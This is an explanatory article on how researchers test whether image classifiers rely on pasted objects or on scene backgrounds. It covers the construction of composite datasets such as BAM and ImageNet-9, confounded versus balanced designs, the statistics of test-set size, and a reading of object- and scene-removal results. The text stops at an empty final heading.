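# Testing whether image classifiers rely on the scene background or on pasted objects

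## The question, the terms and the basic design

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. If it labels a photograph of a dog on a lawn "dog", the label is correct but doesn't show whether the network used the dog or the grass. If most of the dogs in its training photographs stood on grass, a network that had learned to detect grass would give the same answer, and its accuracy, the share of pictures it labels correctly, would be the same.

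To test whether a classifier relies on the object or the background, researchers cut an object out of one photograph and paste it onto the background of another, such as a dog onto a road. "Background" means every pixel outside the object of interest. Each of these composites has an object label (dog) and a scene label for the kind of place the background shows (road). An object classifier is a network trained on composites to predict the object label, and a scene classifier is one trained on composites to predict the scene label. Researchers usually build each classifier by taking a network already trained on a large collection of photographs and fine-tuning it, which means training it further on the composites.

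Other studies show composites to classifiers that are already trained. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, pasted objects with eight different labels onto backgrounds with eight different labels and scored 40 classifiers on every combination.

In either case, the dataset's maker chooses which objects appear in which scenes. In a balanced dataset, every object appears equally often in every scene, so neither label helps predict the other. A dataset is confounded if certain objects appear mostly or only in certain scenes, which makes each label predictive of the other.

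This kind of confounding creates a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but may not hold in use. Statisticians use the term more narrowly, for a correlation with no causal link. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed how machine-learning researchers use it and found very few papers that rely on causal definitions. Researchers object to a correlation because it is irrelevant to the task, fails on new data, is not one a person would use, or does social harm. For composites, failure on new data matters most because the person making the images can break the link at will.

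*UNMASK* (2026), a study of text classifiers, defines a label y and an attribute a in the data as a spurious pair when P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y), meaning that knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label. The inequality would also hold for a dog's own muzzle and fur, so the definition needs another condition to mark the grass as the wrong clue. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, bases that condition on the task, calling a correlation spurious when the feature is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. It uses the term "shortcut" only when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation.

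### Predictive, readable, used

People often confuse three claims about grass and the label "dog". The first is that grass predicts the label in the data. The second is that an observer can read the presence of grass from the network's activations, the numbers that its layers compute on the way to an answer. The third is that the network uses the grass. Only the third claim is about reliance, which means how much a classifier's output changes when somebody changes one part of the image and keeps the rest the same.

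Backgrounds predict objects in ordinary photographs. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), networks trained only on backgrounds reached about 40–50% accuracy, compared with 11% for random guessing. This accuracy measures how much information the backgrounds hold, but a network trained on whole photographs could in principle ignore that information.

A strong correlation in the training data is not evidence that a network uses it, even if the network could easily have done so. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones on a set in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. Colour alone would have given 90% accuracy, but when they flipped the colour of each test bar and held everything else fixed, the network gave the same answer. Colour did affect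 the output when the split was 99 to 1, so the result does not show that networks generally ignore such correlations.

A feature can be readable from a network's activations even if the network does not rely on it. Researchers usually read features with a probe, a small and often linear classifier trained to predict the feature from the activations. A high score means that the information is present, but it may remain from earlier processing and play no part in later computation, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. *Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021) found this with the same kind of coloured bars, now with colour and orientation independent of each other. The network judged orientation with 100% test accuracy and did not rely on colour, but linear classifiers still found a red-to-green direction in its activations. *Probing the Probing Paradigm*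 (2020) reports the same for language models, where probes reliably recovered linguistic properties that the models could not use for their task.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, took both measurements on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches, after fine-tuning it to count black shapes. In the last layers, a probe on a patch that contained a shape recovered the total count with over 90% accuracy, but transplanting that patch's activations from another image left the network's answer unchanged. In the middle layers, the probes recovered the count poorly, but the transplant changed the answer. Although the experiment covered only one network and toy images, it is enough to show that probe accuracy, whether high or low, can't by itself prove whether a network uses the information.

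To establish that a classifier relies on a feature, a researcher has to change that feature and see whether the output changes. This is hard to do with ordinary photographs, because a dog on a beach is likely to differ from a dog on a lawn in pose, light and distance as well as background. A composite can keep the same dog and replace everything around it.

### Two objects and two scenes

Suppose the maker has 1,000 composites to divide among the four combinations of two objects (a dog and a car) and two scenes (grass and road).

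| | Balanced: grass | Balanced: road | Fully confounded: grass | Fully confounded: road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 250 | 250 | 500 | 0 |
| Car | 250 | 250 | 0 | 500 |

In the balanced set, half of the pictures with grass and half of the pictures with a road show a dog, so the background gives no information about the object. In the fully confounded set, every picture with grass shows a dog and every picture with a road shows a car.

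Two hypothetical classifiers are both trained on the confounded set to predict the object label. One uses only the object, and the other uses only the background.

| Composite | Object-user answers | Background-user answers |
|---|---|---|
| Dog on grass | dog | dog |
| Car on road | car | car |
| Dog on road | dog | car |
| Car on grass | car | dog |

A test set drawn from the same distribution as the training data contains only dogs on grass and cars on roads. A classifier that uses the object and one that uses the background both score 100% on it, and adding more pictures of the same kind would not distinguish them. The combinations missing from training, dogs on roads and cars on grass, are called the off-diagonal cells because of their position in the table of counts. On these pictures, the classifier that uses the object scores 100% and the one that uses the background scores zero.

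*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) bases its experiments on this contrast and proves the general rule. If each of two cues takes L values and every combination is equally common, a classifier that follows one cue perfectly scores 1/L under the labels of the other, because the two labels agree only on the L diagonal cells out of L². The score is 50% for two objects by two scenes and 10% for ten by ten. It also depends on which cells the tester counts. In the two-by-two example, a classifier that uses only the background scores 50% under the object labels over all four cells, the same as guessing, but 0% over the off-diagonal cells alone. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) therefore recommends labelling the off-diagonal test images once by each cue and comparing the accuracies.

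Overall accuracy can hide a classifier's reliance on the background even when the confounding is only partial. If the maker had put 450 dogs on grass and 50 on the road, and the reverse for the cars, a classifier that used only the background would score 90% on a matching test set, while one that used the object would score 100%. A tester who saw only the 90% could attribute the shortfall to ordinary mistakes. The tester therefore needs a separate score for the off-diagonal cells, which hold the dogs on the road and the cars on grass.

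Real classifiers seldom match either extreme. One might label 70% of the off-diagonal pictures correctly, or label them all correctly but with less confidence when the dog stands on the road. Reliance includes smaller shifts like this loss of confidence because it concerns the whole output, whereas accuracy changes only when the top answer does.

When the data are fully confounded, a network can reach zero training error with either of the two clues, so the data don't determine which one it learns. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that training to minimise average error then tends to favour the feature that is easier to learn. Experiments by Scimeca and colleagues support this for simple drawn shapes. When colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the label equally well, three quite different types of network relied on colour,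 with close to 100% accuracy under the colour labels. Those results don't show whether a dog is easier to learn than a lawn, which is one reason to run the test on pictures that contain both.

### The same test in both directions

In the example, the background was the nuisance only because the task was to name the object. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* uses waterbirds and landbirds to show how this depends on the task. The water behind the birds is a spurious clue when the task is to tell them apart by their own characteristics, but when the task is to go by habitat, the water is the relevant feature and the bird's appearance is spurious.

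Testers can therefore use the same four composites to test a scene classifier. The correct labels become "grass" and "road", and the classifier should ignore the dog and the car.

Because object and background are fully confounded here, "dog" and "grass" apply to the same 500 images, so an object classifier and a scene classifier would receive the same training data with different label names. Scimeca and colleagues note this for their own diagonal sets. The correct answers for the two tasks differ only on off-diagonal images, so once these are included, no classifier can be fully correct on both tasks.

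### From cows on beaches to BAM

An often-cited early illustration is a figure in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) with three pictures of cows. The recognition system labelled a cow on an Alpine pasture "cow" with a score of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the top labels were "no person", "water" and "beach", with no animal among them. For another cow by the water, the closest label was "mammal". The opposite error also occurs. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) mentions that a network might label a lush hillside with no animals as a herd of grazing sheep. People also recognise an object more quickly in its expected place, but missing context affects their answers much less than it affects a network's.

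Anecdotes like these don't show how much of the trouble comes from the background, and larger collections of photographs did not settle the question. ObjectNet, a 2019 test set, contains 50,000 photographs of everyday objects with varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. Its makers reported that the leading classifiers of the time did about 40–45% worse on it than on ImageNet, the standard collection. Borji (2021), in *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, gave networks only the box around each object and recovered about 10–15% in performance relative to the published figures, or 20–30% when the same code handled both the boxes and the full pictures. Using only the box removes neighbouring objects along with the background and leaves the odd angles in place, so even this gain can't be attributed to the background alone.

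The dataset that put object and scene labels on the same images came from a different line of work. Yang and Kim (2019), in *BIM*, wanted to grade interpretability methods, which are meant to show which parts of an input mattered to a network. To do that, they needed to know beforehand what the networks relied on. They made 100,000 images by pasting objects from ten classes into scenes from ten classes, and gave each image both labels. The released version, described on the *BIM* page of PyPI, the public index of Python packages, has the same images in two folders, one with object labels and the other with scene labels.

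Yang and Kim first called the dataset BIM, for Benchmark Interpretability Methods, then renamed it BAM, for Benchmarking Attribution Methods, in a later version of the paper. Both names are still used. Goyal and colleagues call it COCO-Miniplaces, after the photo collections that supplied the objects and the scenes.

In the standard BAM set, every object class appears in every scene class, and Schrouff and colleagues describe the labels as "carefully balanced in a way that prevents confounding". Yang and Kim made a series of confounded variants by pasting a dog into one scene class, then two, and so on up to all ten. For another variant, Goyal and colleagues kept only two easily confused scenes, bathroom and shower, and in one version pasted an object into 99% of the bathrooms and 1% of the showers. Results from these variants do not apply to classifiers trained on standard BAM, where the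 background carries no information about the object label and an object classifier can ignore it without losing accuracy.

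## Building the composite images

### The BAM recipe

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built BAM from two public photo collections. The objects came from MSCOCO (COCO), a collection of everyday photographs in which annotators traced the outline of each object. The scenes came from MiniPlaces, a collection of small photographs sorted by type of place. The ten object classes include backpack, bird and dog, and the ten scene classes include bamboo forest, bedroom and corn field.

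COCO provides a mask for each object, which marks the pixels that belong to it. Yang and Kim copied only those pixels. A rectangular cut around a dog would have included a border of lawn, and an object classifier could have learned to recognise dogs by that border.

They also discarded every scene photograph that already contained one of the ten kinds of object. Suppose a bedroom photograph shows a dog asleep on the bed, and a backpack is pasted onto it. A classifier that answers "dog" is marked wrong even though there is a dog in the image, and if a tester later removes the backpack to test the classifier on the background alone, the dog remains. Unfiltered scenes would also restore some of the natural link between objects and places, since dogs appear in bedrooms more often than in corn fields.

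Yang and Kim rescaled each object to between a third and a half of the scene image. MiniPlaces images are 128 by 128 pixels, so an object would be roughly 43 to 64 pixels long if the fraction refers to its longer side, which the paper doesn't specify. The upper limit keeps most of the scene visible to a scene classifier, and the lower limit keeps the object from becoming tiny. The same range applies to all objects, from birds to backpacks, so size is a weak cue to the object label.

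Each composite image had the object at a random position in the scene. If the object were always in the middle, an object classifier could learn to use only that region and a scene classifier could learn to ignore it, without either having to distinguish objects from scenes by their appearance.

Each of the 100 combinations has 1,000 images, so the set is balanced. The release, described on PyPI's *BAM* page, also includes each validation image's object position and mask, along with a set of scenes without pasted objects. Anyone building a similar set should save the positions and masks while making the images, because removal tests require locating the object's pixels again.

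### Unusable cut-outs and scenes that are not empty

In *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2020) thought BAM's ten objects and ten scenes were too few for a benchmark, so they tried to extend it to all 80 COCO objects and 100 MiniPlaces scenes. They found that a huge number of the cut-outs were defective. Many showed only a tiny, unrecognisable patch of the object. In the original photograph, a viewer can identify a mostly hidden chair from the table in front of it, but the cut-out doesn't include the table.

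To remove these, they put each cut-out on a black background and ran Faster R-CNN on it, a network that draws boxes around objects and gives each a label and a confidence score. They kept a cut-out only if the detector labelled it correctly with more than 50% confidence, then dropped every class with fewer than 500 remaining cut-outs, which reduced the 80 classes to 53. They ran the same detector on the scenes and discarded any photograph in which it found an object with more than 50% confidence, but kept all 100 scene classes. The enlarged set has 5,300 object-scene combinations with nearly 500 training images each, or 2,646,328 in total, and another 378,830 images for validation.

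This scene filter is much stricter than BAM's. COCO's categories include beds, chairs and sinks, so the filter keeps only bedrooms in which the detector found no bed. These scenes have no competing objects, but they are unusual bedrooms, and a scene classifier trained on them may learn to rely on walls and curtains.

Detectors also make mistakes, which affect cut-outs and scenes differently. In *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context*, Yang, Jordan and colleagues (2025) compared four detectors with human judgements on 1,000 photographs to which a generative model had added an object. The detector they chose, YOLOv8x, was right 94% of the time when it reported the object, but it found only 68% of the objects that people had confirmed. Another detector, GroundingDINO, was right 96% of the time but found just 39%. The rates for real cut-outs may differ. When a detector with this profile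 filters cut-outs, a miss discards one usable object, but when it filters scenes, a miss leaves a dog in a scene that the maker believes is empty. This is a reason to use a lower confidence threshold for scenes than for objects, though Li, Bai and colleagues used 50% for both.

Smeu, Burceanu and colleagues (2023) ran into the same problem with COCO's cut-outs when they built COCOShift for *Robust Novelty Detection through Style-Conscious Feature Ranking*. They wanted to detect new kinds of object while ignoring new surroundings. They pasted food, electronic devices and kitchenware onto landscapes from Places365, a larger collection of scene photographs, and sorted the landscapes into nine groups such as forest, seaside and farm. They kept a composite only if CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, picked the right object from the list of COCO classes in use. They ran the same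 test on the cut-outs on a white background.

In a study of backgrounds, it matters a great deal whether the filter is applied to the cut-out alone or to the finished composite. Filtering finished composites removes the cases in which the background stopped CLIP from recognising the object, which are the cases the study is meant to find. It can also unbalance the dataset, if more forks pass the filter in fields than in forests. Checking each cut-out against plain white or black gives one result that applies to every scene it is pasted into. Losing the filtered cases matters less for novelty detection, which tests whether a method recognises an unfamiliar object at all.

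Any filter that uses a recognition network, even on a plain background, also biases the selection towards objects that networks recognise without context. It discards half-hidden and blurred objects, for which a classifier may rely most on the background, so tests on the remaining composites may underestimate that reliance.

Li's 2026 study of 40 trained classifiers avoided this by filtering objects by geometry. An object qualified if its longer side measured at least 96 pixels, its box stayed at least two pixels from every edge of the photograph, and its mask filled at least a quarter of the box. The rules also excluded annotations that covered a crowd. Of 24,522 objects, 7,410 qualified, from 3,198 photographs, and Li used only the largest one from each photograph. Li didn't use a network to choose the objects, but the rules don't guarantee that a person could name every cut-out.

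### Random or fixed size and position

Li, Bai and colleagues kept BAM's random sizes and positions. Li fixed both, centring each object and scaling its longer side to 134 pixels in a 224-pixel picture. If a classifier then recognises a car over sky but misses the same car over grass, size and position can't be the reason, because they are the same in both pictures. With random placement, the car over grass might be smaller. Such differences average out over many images, but a single pair can't show that the background caused the error.

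Fixing the pasted object's size and position limits the result to that size and position. The centre is a natural choice for classifiers trained on photographs. *HiddenObjects* (2026) reports that objects in COCO, ImageNet and other standard collections are concentrated near the middle of the picture, so an object pasted into a corner is unusual in its position as well as its background.

Whether to vary the object's position should depend on how the images will be used. Li's classifiers never trained on the composites, so they could not learn that the object is always in the centre. BAM's images are also used for training, so the object's position needs to vary.

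The third option is to vary many settings and record them all. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) did this in *How Far Is Too Far?* for ImageNet-OOC1k, a dataset for measuring how recognition changes as the background becomes less related to the object. They drew the object's longer dimension at random between 50% and 60% of the background's, then limited width and height separately to at least 100 pixels and at most half of the background's, which can squash the object slightly. They chose its position at random within a 5% margin, varied brightness by up to 10% and colour saturation by up to 5%, and rotated 30% of objects by up to 10 degrees. Keeping the settings for each composite let them check later whether size or position explained their results.

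### Where the background comes from

BAM's backgrounds are photographs of places, so all their pixels are real. The alternative is to remove an object from its original photograph and have a program fill the hole, which is called inpainting. The filled area contains invented pixels, but the rest of the background shows surroundings in which that kind of object really appeared. Researchers can then compare a bird in front of its own branch with a bird in front of another animal's habitat.

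*Noise or Signal*, the 2020 study behind the ImageNet-9 test images, avoids learned inpainting because it can put back the object that was removed. For example, if an insect is cut out of a photo of a flower, an inpainting network may have learned that insects often sit on flowers and fill the gap with an insect.

Bersch and colleagues did use an inpainting network, but under human supervision, because fully automatic filling had often left duplicated textures, implausible structures or remnants of the object. A person marked the region to remove, repeated the filling when necessary and kept only backgrounds that passed inspection by eye. This inspection catches a visible insect but would miss fainter traces that a network can still pick up. The manual work also limits the number of backgrounds. ImageNet-OOC1k has 1,137, of which 558 show nature, 533 show human surroundings and 46 fit neither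 group. The 12,321 objects, from 918 classes, need no such work because the ImageNet-S collection already supplies their masks. Pairing every object with every background would give about 14 million composites. For their main experiment, Bersch and colleagues made 953,862 from 260 backgrounds and up to four objects per class.

The tester must also choose whether a background should show a whole scene or a single material. A photograph of a football field shows grass but also goalposts, lines and perhaps a stand, so if a classifier gets it wrong, the tester can't tell which of these was responsible. Li cut square crops in which one label, such as grass, covered at least 90% of the pixels. No pixel could lie inside an annotated object, and at most 5% could lack a label. The labels came from COCO-Stuff, which extends COCO by also marking materials such as sky and snow. Li kept the eight most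 common backgrounds: sky, tree, concrete wall, grass, snow, sea, building and clouds.

With these crops, a tester can show which surface misleads an object classifier, for example that grass lowers its accuracy on airplanes. Whole scenes are better for testing a scene classifier, because viewers recognise a place such as a bedroom from its furniture and layout rather than from any single material.

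### Pasted or generated images

Pasting is a weighted average. In Li's version, a pixel of the composite takes the value

(a·u + (255 − a)·v) / 255,

rounded to a whole number, where u is the object's pixel, v is the background's pixel and a is the value of the mask, from 0 to 255. Inside the object a is 255, so only the object counts, and outside it a is 0. Along the outline a lies in between and the two pictures mix. Apart from this thin border, the car over snow has exactly the same pixels as the car over the sea. It also has the same light and shadows, and no tyre tracks in the snow, so a pasted car often looks pasted.

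Generating the whole image avoids the seam around a pasted object. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) made *Spawrious*, a set of pictures of four dog breeds in six settings, such as jungle, beach and snow, using the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4. They wrote each prompt by filling a template with a breed, a fur colour, a pose, a setting and a time of day. The generator sometimes left out the dog, so they used a second model to caption each picture and kept only pictures whose captions contained important keywords such as "dog". They produced 3,168 images per combination of breed and setting, and 152,064 in total across two kinds of link between breeds and settings.

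Lynch and colleagues wanted realistic pictures with detailed backgrounds because they thought image corruptions and cartoon styles could make it harder to compare training methods. They made the task hard by choosing similar classes, dog breeds, rather than classes such as dogs and cars. Generating the images suits both aims and allows any number of images for each combination of breed and background.

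Text-to-image generation works much less well for swapping backgrounds. Changing "beach" to "jungle" in a prompt changes the dog as well as the place, so either could be why the classifier's answer changes. The generator was also trained on photographs, so it may give dogs in snow thicker coats. A filter that checks captions for the word "dog" would miss these differences, and would also accept a corgi when the prompt specified a labrador.

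Yang, Jordan and colleagues kept real COCO photographs and used Stable Diffusion to draw one new object into each, with up to three attempts per image. But again, the same object never appears on two backgrounds. They also noted that newer generators, including Flux and Qwen Image, drew objects that suit the scene more convincingly but were worse at drawing objects that don't belong there. Pasting is still the more direct way to measure reliance, provided that the maker checks how the pasting itself affects the classifier.

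### The versions of ImageNet-9

*Noise or Signal* builds ImageNet-9 from ImageNet photographs of objects in their original surroundings, making several altered copies of each photograph. It groups the photographs into nine broad classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Narrower classes would have had too few photographs with bounding boxes, which are rectangles that mark where an object is. Each class has 5,045 training images and 450 test images, all with exactly one bounding box.

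| Version | What happens to the object | What happens to the background |
|---|---|---|
| Only-BG-B | A black rectangle covers its box | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-T | Strips of background fill its box | Unchanged |
| No-FG | Its silhouette turns black | Unchanged |
| Only-FG | Unchanged | Black |
| Mixed-Same | Unchanged | From a random image of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | Unchanged | From an image of a random class |
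| Mixed-Next | Unchanged | From an image of the next class in the list |

The three background-only versions reveal different things about the removed object. A black silhouette of a bird still shows the bird's shape, and a black rectangle shows roughly how large the object was and whether it was tall or wide. For the tiled version, the makers took the largest strip of the photograph outside the box around the object, repeated it to fill a whole picture, and used that picture to cover the box. This hides the object's shape and makes the edges of the box less distinct. They left out photographs whose box took up more than 90% of the picture, because almost no background would have remained.

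For the versions that need the object's outline, they used GrabCut, an algorithm that separates an object from its surroundings by colour and edges. GrabCut makes mistakes, so they removed by hand the test-set cut-outs that missed the object or kept much of its background. They did not do this for the training images, so those are rougher.

All three mixed versions take their new backgrounds from the tiled set, so the backgrounds no longer contain their original objects. The same-class version puts a bird, for example, in front of another bird's surroundings. Its images go through the same cutting and pasting as those of the random-class version, and the two differ only in where the background comes from. The gap between the two accuracies therefore measures the effect of the background's class, with most of the damage from pasting cancelled out.

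Unlike BAM, ImageNet-9 has no scene labels. A background counts as an "insect" background if the original photo showed an insect in front of it, whether the background is a leaf or a kitchen table. Researchers can use the dataset to test whether an object classifier relies on such backgrounds, but not to train a scene classifier as they can with BAM.

### How many images

The number of composites is the number of objects times the number of scenes times the images per combination. For BAM this is 10 × 10 × 1,000 = 100,000. Yang and Kim drew 90% of the images at random for training, which leaves about 100 test images per combination.

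If a classifier labels a share p of n independent test images correctly, the standard error of that accuracy is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

If a classifier is 90% accurate on the 100 images of dogs in bedrooms, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points. The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 84% to 96%. For the same accuracy over all 10,000 test images, the margin is only 0.6 points either way. BAM can therefore measure a classifier's overall accuracy precisely, but differences of a few points between single combinations could easily be due to chance.

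Measuring accuracy on each combination to within 2 percentage points would require 0.9 × 0.1 × (1.96 / 0.02)² ≈ 864 test images per combination, or 86,400 for the whole grid. If a tenth of the images were used for testing, the full dataset would need 864,000 images. With the 53 objects and 100 scenes of the enlarged BAM, the test set alone would need about 4.6 million. Using more kinds of object and scene makes a result more general, but leaves fewer images for each combination if the total stays the same.

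The following figures assume an accuracy of 80% and independent images.

| Test set | Images in the smallest group | Standard error | Images in all | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAM | About 100 per combination | 4.0 points | 10,000 | 0.4 points |
| Enlarged BAM | About 71 per combination | 4.7 points | 378,830 | 0.07 points |
| Li's COCO composites | 100 per combination | 4.0 points | 6,400 | 0.5 points |
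| ImageNet-9, one version | 450 per class | 1.9 points | 4,050 | 0.6 points |

Several smaller datasets also paste COCO objects onto Places scenes. SceneCOCO, from *Learning Representations that Support Robust Transfer of Predictors* (2021), has 10,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels. *Adaptive Contextual Perception* (2023) pairs ten objects with ten scenes at the same resolution and uses 1,000 images per test set. *OccamNets* (2022) describes COCO-on-Places as having nine classes and 900 test images. At 80% accuracy, the standard error with 900 images is 1.3 points overall, and about 4 points for a single class if the classes are equally large. These datasets take little compute to train on and are good enough to detect large effects.

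The formula gives too small a standard error when composites share photographs. Li's 6,400 composites come from only 1,600 photographs, because each cut-out appears once over each of the eight backgrounds. The 800 composites with cars thus show 100 different cars. If these composites were independent, an accuracy of 80% would have a standard error of 1.4 points. If a classifier either recognised a given car on every background or missed it on every background, the 800 composites would provide no more information than 100 independent images, and the standard error would be 4 points. The actual standard error lies between these values. With m composites per cut-out and a correlation r between their outcomes, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. For m = 8 and r = 0.5, the factor is 4.5, which gives a standard error of 3 points.

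Li dealt with this by resampling photographs instead of composites, drawing 2,000 new sets with replacement and recalculating the accuracy for each. The spread of the results served as the uncertainty. Bersch and colleagues used standard errors in their regressions that allow for shared backgrounds and shared objects.

Reusing source photographs also affects how to split the images into training and test sets. Splitting finished composites at random can put the same bedroom in both sets, with a dog in training and a backpack in the test, so a network can score well by memorizing the room. Splitting the source photographs before pasting prevents this.

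Reusing cut-outs makes comparisons between backgrounds more precise. Suppose a classifier recognises 80 of 100 dogs on grass and 70 of 100 on a road. If these are different dogs, the difference of 10 points has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or 6.1 points, and the 95% interval includes zero. Now suppose they are the same 100 dogs, and the classifier recognises 14 only on grass and 4 only on the road. The other 82 get the same result on both backgrounds, so they don't affect the difference. The standard error of the difference falls to √(14 + 4 − 10² / 100) / 100, or 4.1 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 18 points.

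## Fine-tuning an object classifier and a scene classifier and removing what each should need

The removal test also compares a classifier's accuracy on versions of the same image: the full composite, a copy without the object, and a copy without the background. Yang and Kim ran this test on an object classifier and a scene classifier they had fine-tuned on BAM.

### Two networks, one set of images

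Both networks are ResNet-50s, a common design with 50 layers, most of which apply small filters across the picture. Yang and Kim started from weights trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned every layer on 90,000 composites, keeping the other 10,000 for testing. An ImageNet network has 1,000 outputs, one per label, so adapting it to BAM also means replacing its last layer with one that has ten.

The two training runs differed only in their labels, so any difference in how the two networks respond to the same altered image must come from the labels or from chance variation in training. Yang and Kim trained one network of each kind, so they could not measure that variation.

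The test is worth running even though the labels are balanced. Certain objects and surroundings often appear together in ImageNet's photographs, so the starting weights may already associate grass with "dog". This association no longer reduces the training error on balanced images, but fine-tuning might not remove it completely.

Because Yang and Kim split the composites at random, the same scene photograph could appear in both training and test images. *MiniPlaces Challenge*, the documentation for the MIT course contest that supplied the scene collection, lists 1,000 training and 100 validation photographs for each type of place. BAM has 10,000 composites per type of scene, so each photograph appears nine or ten times on average, and more often after photographs with unwanted objects are removed. Suppose ten composites use the same bedroom photograph and each has a 90% chance of being in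 the training set. For any one of them in the test set, the chance that none of the other nine was used in training is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion.

This leak may have inflated the scene classifier's accuracy. But a network that memorises a room is still using the background, so the leak doesn't affect the question of which part of the image the network relies on.

### Reading the six accuracies

Yang and Kim removed the object by using the original scene photograph, which has no hole to fill. They removed the scene by turning every pixel outside the object grey. With ten equally common labels, random guessing gives 10% accuracy.

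| | Composite | Scene without object | Object on grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object classifier | 91.1% | 9.7% | 93.1% |
| Scene classifier | 94.0% | 95.5% | 9.8% |

These figures are from the later version of the paper. The first version gives 93.6% instead of 95.5% for the scene classifier with the object removed, but the other five accuracies are the same.

The accuracies on composites already limit how often either network could be using the wrong part of the image. Suppose the object classifier answered from the background alone on a share b of the images, and from the object on the rest, always correctly. In a balanced set, answers based on the background are right 10% of the time, so the overall accuracy would be

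(1 − b) + 0.1b = 1 − 0.9b.

An accuracy of 91.1% gives b ≈ 9.9%. The scene classifier's accuracy of 94.0% gives b ≈ 6.7%. These are upper limits, because some errors will be ordinary ones, such as mistaking a blurred bird for a dog.

The object classifier scores 93.1% on grey backgrounds, so it can recognise the objects without any scene. The scene classifier scores 95.5% (93.6% in the first version), so it doesn't need the pasted object. These two results are the main evidence that each network relies on what it should.

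The two scores near 10% look like the most dramatic result, but they are much weaker evidence. An empty bedroom has no correct object label of its own, so the tester has to keep the label of the composite it came from. Because the set is balanced, that label is equally likely to be any of the ten. Let q(o | s) be the share of empty pictures of scene s for which the classifier answers o. Its accuracy is then

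Σₛ Σₒ (1/10)(1/10) q(o | s) = 1/10,

because the shares for each scene add up to 1. The result is 10% whatever the classifier does. A classifier that answered "bird" for every bamboo forest and "backpack" for every bedroom would be responding strongly to the background, and it would still score about 10%. The same argument applies to the scene classifier when it sees only an object on grey.

With 10,000 images, the standard error of a 10% accuracy is 0.3 percentage points, so 9.7% and 9.8% are both within one standard error of chance. These scores are a useful check on the images, because a score of 15% would have meant that the test labels were unbalanced or that some trace of the object remained. Yang and Kim took the chance-level scores to confirm that the irrelevant part provides no evidence for the prediction, but in a balanced set, a classifier that uses the background badly can score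 at chance just like one that ignores it.

Accuracy on the background alone is more informative for ordinary photographs, whose backgrounds are not balanced. Bersch and colleagues found that all 35 of their classifiers did better on backgrounds alone than chance, which is 0.1% for 1,000 labels. Those classifiers could get information about the object from its surroundings, which BAM's design rules out.

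### Why accuracy can rise when part of the image goes

The object classifier's accuracy rose 2.0 points when grey replaced the scene. The first version of the paper also reports that 98.4% of its correct answers stayed correct. Of the roughly 9,110 composites it had labelled correctly, it therefore got about 146 wrong on grey. It labelled about 9,310 images correctly on grey, so it must have corrected about 346 earlier mistakes.

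| Object classifier | Correct on grey | Wrong on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on composite | 8,964 | 146 |
| Wrong on composite | 346 | 544 |

The standard error for paired images is √(346 + 146 − 200² / 10,000) / 10,000, or about 0.22 points, so the 95% interval for the gain is roughly 1.6 to 2.4 points. Allowing for shared photographs would widen the interval, but chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the gain. In the table, about 4.9% of the images changed between right and wrong, more than twice the net gain.

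The likely reason is that a real background makes the object harder to find. A classifier has to tell a backpack in a bedroom apart from pillows and furniture, while on grey there is nothing else in the picture. Li found something similar with 40 classifiers that never trained on composites. In the first of Li's image sets, no combination of object label and background label clearly raised accuracy by more than one point over the same objects on grey.

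For the scene classifier, removing the object uncovers part of the scene. An object in a square box with sides a third to half as long as the picture's would hide at most 11% to 25% of the picture. That could explain a rise in accuracy from 94.0% to 95.5%, but the first version of the paper reports a slight fall, to 93.6%. In that version, 98.3% of the correct answers stayed correct, which implies that about 160 answers became wrong and about 120 became right. Until someone reruns the test, we can't safely say that removing the objects helped this network, though it did little harm in either version.

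### Small changes in confidence

The later version also reports how often each network became more confident once the irrelevant part was removed. This happened on 86.7% of images for one network and 79.5% for the other, but the higher figure belongs to the object classifier in the table and to the scene classifier in the text. Random fluctuations would have raised and lowered confidence about equally often, so both networks respond to the part they should ignore, even though it seldom changes their answers.

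To measure the size of the change, the first version uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For output probabilities p and q on two versions of an image, this is

Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ),

which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. When the answer stayed the same, the median divergence was 7.9 × 10⁻⁸ for the object classifier and 7.7 × 10⁻⁸ for the scene classifier. When the answer changed, the medians were 2.2 and 1.0. For a network that had been certain of one label, a divergence of 2.2 would mean that the label's probability had fallen to about 11%.

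A value near 10⁻⁷ is small partly because the networks were very certain to begin with. A classifier turns raw scores, called logits, into probabilities, and once one label is far ahead, large changes in its lead barely affect its probability. With two labels, for example, cutting the correct label's lead from 18 units to 16 raises the wrong label's probability from about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, which gives a divergence of about 7 × 10⁻⁸. Yang and Kim's medians are therefore compatible with logit shifts of a couple of units. Such shifts don't matter for clear images, but they could change the answer for an image on which two labels are nearly tied. The medians also don't show how much the most affected images changed.

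### Why the result is expected, and what it leaves open

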